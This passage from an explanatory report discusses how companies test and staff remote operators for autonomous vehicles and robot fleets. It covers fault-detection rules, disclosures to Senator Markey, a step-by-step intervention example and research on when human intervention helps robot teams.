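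- every needless stop and every cancelled test

The company needs to decide in advance what results will make it change something. A rule that allows no misses in 60 faults sounds strict and safe, but an operator who misses only 2% of faults would fail it about 70% of the time. If the limit is four misses, she would reach it only about 3% of the time, while an operator who misses 10% would reach it about 86% of the time. For the example fleet, reasonable rules might be:

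| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to three misses in the last 60 faults, all minor, and times within the limits | Keep 20 robots and continue testing |
| Four or more misses, mostly when requests were waiting | Cut the fleet to ten robots until she passes new tests |
| Four or more misses, mostly in quiet periods | Keep the fleet as it is, shorten the time between breaks and add related work |
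| A correct decision that came too late for the hazard | Give that hazard to the robots, or stop the tasks that cause it |
| A missed fault that could have injured somebody, with no protection on the robot | Halt every robot exposed to that hazard until the company has fixed the cause |
| An operator unfit to continue and nobody to relieve her | Send all the robots to their stopping places |

Cutting the fleet can make the operator more likely to miss faults. With ten robots, she would be busy for a quarter of her time instead of half. That would help if she missed faults because she was overloaded, but it would probably make things worse if she missed them because she was bored.

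Sixty shifts is also a long time to wait if an operator's performance drops suddenly. The company could look into the cause whenever she misses two of any five consecutive faults, even if the misses sometimes turn out to be bad luck.

How managers use the results can affect whether operators report their mistakes. Waymo told Markey that it imposes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by remedial training. This takes an unprepared person off the job quickly, but an agent who expects it has a reason to hide a near miss. Aurora says it doesn't retaliate against employees who report safety concerns or fatigue. The example company could remove an operator from the console after a dangerous miss but promise not to discipline anyone who reports their own mistake.

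### What outsiders can check

A fleet's customers, regulators and neighbours usually have none of these records. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, for example per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions change the vehicle's plan. According to his office, all seven refused to give the frequency.

Their reasons differed. May Mobility argued in its letter that companies don't measure the rate in the same way, so the numbers could mislead. Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers and cited trade secrets for the inquiries it hadn't addressed. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material", because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

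Waymo has a point, since a car that requests confirmation it doesn't need may still drive well. But Waymo also withheld the share of sessions that change the plan, which would have helped outsiders distinguish those requests from the ones that mattered. Mary Cummings, who ran the boredom study, gave a less flattering explanation in remarks to Wired that Futurism repeated, saying that disclosure would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Outsiders can't tell whether she is right without the numbers.

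Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. This suggests that the cars have become better at passing obstacles, but it doesn't show the total number of interactions. The share would also have fallen if all other requests had tripled.

Some of the information the companies disclosed is easy to compare but is weak evidence of whether operators are ready. Average one-way network delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticized Waymo because its delay was 250 milliseconds for agents overseas and 150 for those in the United States. That difference could matter in remote driving, but it is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to read a scene and give advice. The senator's concern that Waymo's overseas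 agents need no American driving licence is more relevant, since they have to know local traffic rules, though a licence doesn't show that an agent will notice a wrong suggestion during a night shift.

The letters describe some checks on performance. Waymo retrains and recertifies its agents every six months and uses recordings of real events in its training. Tesla audits randomly chosen help requests and takes operators off duty for coaching if it finds gaps in their knowledge. Zoox says it regularly tests and audits its staff. None of the seven letters describes planting unannounced faults during a shift or gives an error rate. Audits of help requests also can't find problems that no vehicle reported.

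Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a facility and, according to Waymo, confirmed that its policies and practices followed industry best practice. An outside audit is better evidence than the company's word alone, but auditors can confirm that training takes place without measuring how often trained agents miss a fault.

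The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on the day it published the findings that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill with reporting requirements. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA opened a public docket in July on updating its guidance for automated vehicles, including remote assistance and safety management systems. Updated guidance could encourage companies to report how their operators perform but wouldn't by itself require them to.

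A rule or a customer's contract could require figures that are harder to dismiss as misleading, such as the number of interventions per thousand miles that changed a vehicle's plan, the longest 5% of waits for help, and the number of planted faults and how many of them operators missed. None of these would reveal how the driving software works. The first would show competitors how well it works, which is part of what Waymo wants to protect, but the planted-fault results would not. The owner of an industrial site could also reserve the right to choose some of the faults, so that the company running the robots can't set itself an easy test.

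## Intervening in a running mission

An operator who catches every planted fault can still make a real one worse, for example by acting on an old picture or by freeing one robot and stranding two others. She needs a fixed order of steps that is short enough to follow under pressure:

1. Check that the data are current. A command based on a frozen picture may send the robot into something that wasn't there before.
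2. Work out how long she has before somebody could get hurt or the robot can no longer meet its deadline.
3. Protect people. Stop any robot that might hit somebody, and call staff on site if a stopped robot is itself the danger.
4. Choose the least intrusive action that will solve the problem in time.
5. Check what that action will do to the other robots and the plan.
6. Carry it out, confirm that it worked and return control to the robot.
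7. Record what she saw, what she did and why.

The first two steps take seconds if the request is well written. If she sees any sign that a person is in danger, she goes straight to the third step.

### From advice to physical recovery

The least intrusive action leaves the robot doing as much of its own work as possible. The robot then continues to avoid collisions and follow its schedule, and the operator is soon free for the next request.

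| Action | When it suits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The robot can move safely but has misread the scene or needs a route | The robot acts on a wrong answer |
| Pause | The scene is unclear, or the robot is about to make things worse | The robot blocks a passage, and its schedule slips |
| Reassignment | The robot can't finish in time and another has slack | The second robot runs late too, or gets stuck in the same place |
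| Fleet stop | The danger could involve any robot, as in a gas leak | Robots stop in doorways, and every schedule slips at once |
| Remote driving | The way is clear but the robot can't find it | Signal delay, a narrow camera view and nobody watching the other nineteen robots |
| Physical recovery | The robot has broken down, fallen over or lost contact | Somebody has to walk into an area where robots are working |

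The table orders the actions by how much work they leave to the robot, from most to least, which isn't the same as how much they disrupt the plan. A fleet stop takes one click, but a five-minute stop would cut the chance that all 20 robots finish on time from 35% to about 23%, if their other delays are independent. The operator also shouldn't try each action in turn. If a robot has fallen over, advice won't help and she should send somebody at once.

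Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Waymo's agents give advice that the car may reject, while Tesla also lets its staff drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car would travel about 1.1 metres during a one-way delay as long as the one Waymo reported for its overseas agents.

A Waymo car that can't use the advice may have to wait for a roadside crew. Tesla's arrangement may clear a blocked lane sooner, but the person driving sees the road only through cameras. For the example fleet, a reasonable compromise is to allow remote driving at no more than 0.5 metres per second, with the robot's own collision protection switched on. The robot then travels 25 centimetres during a half-second radio delay, instead of 75 at top speed.

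### A blocked corridor

At 11:00, robot 7 stops in the north corridor, where a grey sheet covers the floor from wall to wall. The robot sends the operator a request with the label "plastic sheet" at 55% confidence and a notice that it will wait there if nobody answers. It has an inspection due at 11:30. The operator is busy with another robot and doesn't open the request until 11:03.

She first checks that the clock on the video is running and sees that the last report is one second old. Driving to the inspection through the corridor and carrying it out takes 12 minutes. The south route is 300 metres longer, which adds 3 minutes and 20 seconds at top speed, so she calculates that the robot would have to set off by about 11:14, 11 minutes from now.

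Nobody is in the picture, and the map shows no exit nearby. She pauses the robot so that it won't set off by itself if a draught shifts the sheet. She also asks the site staff to go and look, because somebody could trip on the sheet and she can't tell what is under it.

Telling the robot that it can roll over the sheet would be the quickest solution but also the riskiest, since neither she nor the robot can see what lies underneath. Driving over it by joystick has the same problem and needs the shift manager's approval, which takes nine minutes. Reassigning the inspection would work, but it would use up another robot's slack unnecessarily, since advising this robot to take the south route is enough.

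Before sending it, she checks which other robots it affects. The south route runs through the compressor hall, which only one robot may enter at a time, and robot 12 will be in there until 11:07. Robot 7 would reach the door at 11:06 and wait a minute, which its schedule allows. Robots 3 and 11 are due in the north corridor at 11:08 and 11:15. If she does nothing, both will stop at the sheet and take up more of her time, so she marks the corridor as closed. The planning software then sends them by the south route as well, and both have enough time for the detour.

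At 11:05 she sends the advice and ends the pause. She watches until the robot has turned round and the screen shows it driving itself along the new route, because a robot left paused by mistake looks much like one waiting for the hall. The robot finishes the inspection at about 11:21.

The intervention isn't over yet, because the corridor is still closed. At 11:25 the site staff report that they have removed the sheet and a coil of steel cable that was under it, and she reopens the corridor. If she forgot to reopen it, every later trip that would normally use it would take over three minutes longer.

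Her record contains the times, the picture, the options she rejected and what was under the sheet. It also includes the time she spent on the follow-up, because counting only the two minutes she spent on the request would underestimate the work in staffing calculations.

### When the operator is wrong

If the advice to take the south route had been wrong, the robot would only have been late, but wrongly telling it to roll over the sheet could have damaged the robot or injured somebody. A company should therefore decide in advance which answers could cause harm and require more evidence for those.

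The robot's ability to reject advice offers little protection here, because a robot that requests help identifying something has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In the school bus case, investigators found that the Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote operator.

Even a careful operator will sometimes be wrong. Suppose she answers 40 requests a shift and gets 1% of them wrong. She will make a mistake every two or three shifts, and most of these mistakes will only waste time. If a wrong answer to two of the 40 requests could lead to an injury, she will give a dangerous answer about once in 50 shifts.

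If a second person checked those two answers independently and was also wrong 1% of the time, this would fall to once in 5,000 shifts. But two people looking at the same blurred picture are likely to make the same mistake, so it is better to get new evidence first, such as a picture taken by the robot from another angle. The wording of the request probably matters too, because an operator can answer "Is this a hose?" by accepting the suggestion, but has to look at the picture to answer "What is this?"

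People also make mistakes when they take over the controls. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) quotes an experienced operator about an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the robots' software, took over, and damaged the robots by rolling them over.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) also attributes "a significant fraction of mistakes" in the team's first two competition events to the operator. It cites pressure, too little practice in unknown environments and the need to control several robots from several computers. The team built a better interface before the final.

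### Whether intervention helps

The best evidence comes from Robinson and colleagues' analysis of 16 missions in which a team of robots searched for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins. Four were hour-long runs in natural caves, during which operators drove the robots by remote control for less than nine minutes in total. Directing robots to new areas led to two extra finds, but all four runs ended with the same score.

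The other 12 missions were a controlled experiment on three outdoor courses, each with 16 hidden objects. Two expert operators, each with about 100 runs of experience, completed two half-hour missions apiece on every course. They could direct or drive the three or four robots at any time in the first mission, but could only confirm what the robots found in the second. The table shows how many objects each team found within the half hour.

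| Course and operator | With operator control | Without operator control |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which matches their mission results only if it includes two objects scored after time had run out. Either way, most of the difference comes from one pair of missions. On course 2, an added obstacle left a narrow gap, and one of the autonomous teams got stuck there and missed much of the course. The operator, who could only watch, thought a couple of waypoints or a short drive past a chair would have fixed the problem. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80. The other autonomous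 team on that course found as many objects as its human-directed counterpart, so the robots didn't always need help there.

When the operators intervened, they mostly chose light forms of help. For 70% of the mission time, the robots drove themselves but followed the operator's priorities or tasks, and the operators drove them for only about two minutes per mission on average. Directing the robots left the operators less time for their other job. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they had to leave the robots alone. Some of that difference may come from the order of the missions, because the operators always knew the course by the second one.

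The experiment may also overstate the value of steering. In the autonomous missions, operators weren't allowed to correct a find that the robot had put in the wrong place or mislabelled, even if the picture made the error obvious. Some of the extra finds could therefore have come from correcting reports rather than from steering. Safety staff recorded two emergency stops with operator control and three without, too few to show a difference in safety.

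Afterward, the operators were more willing to leave the robots alone. One said he might rely on the autonomy a bit more. A day earlier, the same operator had said he wanted to intervene more often partly because he was in a bad mood.

Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, instead increased human control. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy*, the team had planned for very little human input, but after field deployments it added a joystick, manual destinations and a way for the supervisor to correct the robots' reports. At the team's first competition event, the supervisor had to correct the reported positions of 8 of the 17 objects that earned points.

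At the final, the supervisor drove robots for a total of 18 minutes out of 60, not counting launches. According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, two interventions that took 14 of those minutes led to 8 of the team's 18 points. The supervisor drove a robot through a narrow cave passage in one and through fog in the other. Biggie and Heckman explain in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* that the software had avoided the passage because the robot was more likely to get stuck there. The supervisor judged the risk worth taking. The supervisor also expected a larger area to explore beyond the fog.

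This is good evidence that a person can see opportunities the software passes up, but it doesn't show how many points the interventions added. There was no comparable run without them, so nobody knows what those robots would have found elsewhere in the same 14 minutes. The supervisor was also overloaded and missed three objects even though information about them had reached the base station. Two short interventions were probably unnecessary because they steered robots away from the course exit, which the software was already designed to avoid.

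The simulation in *Should we get involved?* seems to contradict both accounts. It covered 24 combinations of fleet size, software design and human involvement, with 40 runs of each. Without human involvement, a set of nine requests took about 248 seconds on average. Human intervention added about 43 seconds, and collaboration saved about 21.

Both effects follow largely from the definitions. "Intervention" meant taking a robot away for a different job, which made its original task fail. "Collaboration" meant helping a robot with its existing task, and the simulation assumed that this cut the task's difficulty to a third. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people help robots in practice. They are more useful for estimating the time penalty of taking a robot away. The average penalty was about 67 seconds with four robots but only about 22 with ten, probably because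 a larger team was more likely to have another robot to take over the task.

The three sets of results differ mainly because the operators intervened in different ways. The expert operators on the outdoor courses mostly set priorities for robots that could already reach nearly everything, so they could add little except where a robot got stuck. MARBLE's supervisor drove robots into places they wouldn't enter by themselves. The simulated operator took robots off useful work. Operator skill matters too, since the CERBERUS team's early mistakes came from too little practice and awkward controls.

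In the example fleet, the operator should ask what a robot will do in the next few minutes if she leaves it alone. If it will stay stuck, cause harm or miss a vital inspection, she should act. If it is only slow or doing its inspections in an odd order, she should usually wait. The company can test this rule on harmless delays by having the software randomly choose which ones she may handle, then comparing how long the robots take with and without her help. This would give the company evidence from its own site, which is more useful to it than a result from a cave.

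### Letting the plan absorb an interruption

An intervention disrupts a mission less if the rest of the team can carry on. *Modeling Supervisory Control in Multi-Robot Applications* (Raeissi, 2018) studies this for robotic boats that collect measurements on lakes and rivers. One or a few operators manage 5 to 25 boats, and sometimes have to interrupt the plan because of something the boats can't detect, such as an approaching crewed boat. In many systems the operator then has to restart the whole team plan, which delays every boat.

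Raeissi's method represents the plan as a Petri net, a diagram for processes that run in parallel. Places in the diagram stand for stages of the work, and tokens mark how far the work has got. A transition moves tokens from one place to the next, but only when every place leading into it holds the tokens it needs. In a coloured Petri net, each token also carries data, such as a robot's name and current task.

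In the example fleet, the places for an inspection could be "assigned", "travelling", "inspecting" and "done". Suppose robot 7's token is in "travelling" when the operator needs the robot moved out of a fire crew's way. With an interrupt built into the plan, the following happens:

1. Her command moves robot 7's token from "travelling" to a new place called "interrupted". The token keeps the details of the inspection.
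2. The other nineteen tokens stay where they are, so those robots carry on.
3. When she has finished, the token follows a path that the plan's designer chose in advance. A robot that was travelling can simply resume. One that was halfway through a series of pictures may have to start the series again.
4. If the robot can't continue, the token's inspection goes back to "assigned" for another robot.

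If two robots have to start an inspection together, the transition needs both tokens. The other robot would wait for robot 7 unless the designer has added a path that releases the waiting robot after a few minutes.

Raeissi tested three kinds of interruption. In the first, the operator pulled one boat out of the plan. In the second, all the boats stopped work and went to an assembly point. In the third, several boats had to cross a dangerous area one at a time, so the operator could watch each one closely and drive it if necessary. Compared with plans without a special way of handling interruptions, the method reduced plan completion time by up to 48% and the number of operator actions by up to 80%.

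Those are the best results, not averages, and they come from comparisons with plans that handled interruptions badly. A fleet whose software already repairs its schedule automatically would probably gain less. Trials with real boats showed that the method could work outside a simulation. The designer also has to anticipate where interruptions will happen, because if the plan has no path for one at that point, the operator still has to sort out the rest by hand. The example company could start by planning for the exceptions its operators record most often.

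The plan can also reduce how often robots interrupt the operator. In the second part of the thesis, a boat with a problem can either join the queue for help or try to cope alone, which queueing theorists call balking. The software learns which choice is better given the length of the queue and how serious the problem is. If a boat tries to cope alone and fails, other boats have to take over its tasks. In simulations, this approach reduced idle time and improved the team's results compared with making every boat wait.

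An inspection robot that finds a hose in its path could use the same idea. If three requests are ahead of its own in the operator's queue and there is a clear detour, it can take the detour and report it afterwards. A robot that can't tell whether the object in front of it is a person should stay still and wait for the operator, however long the queue is.
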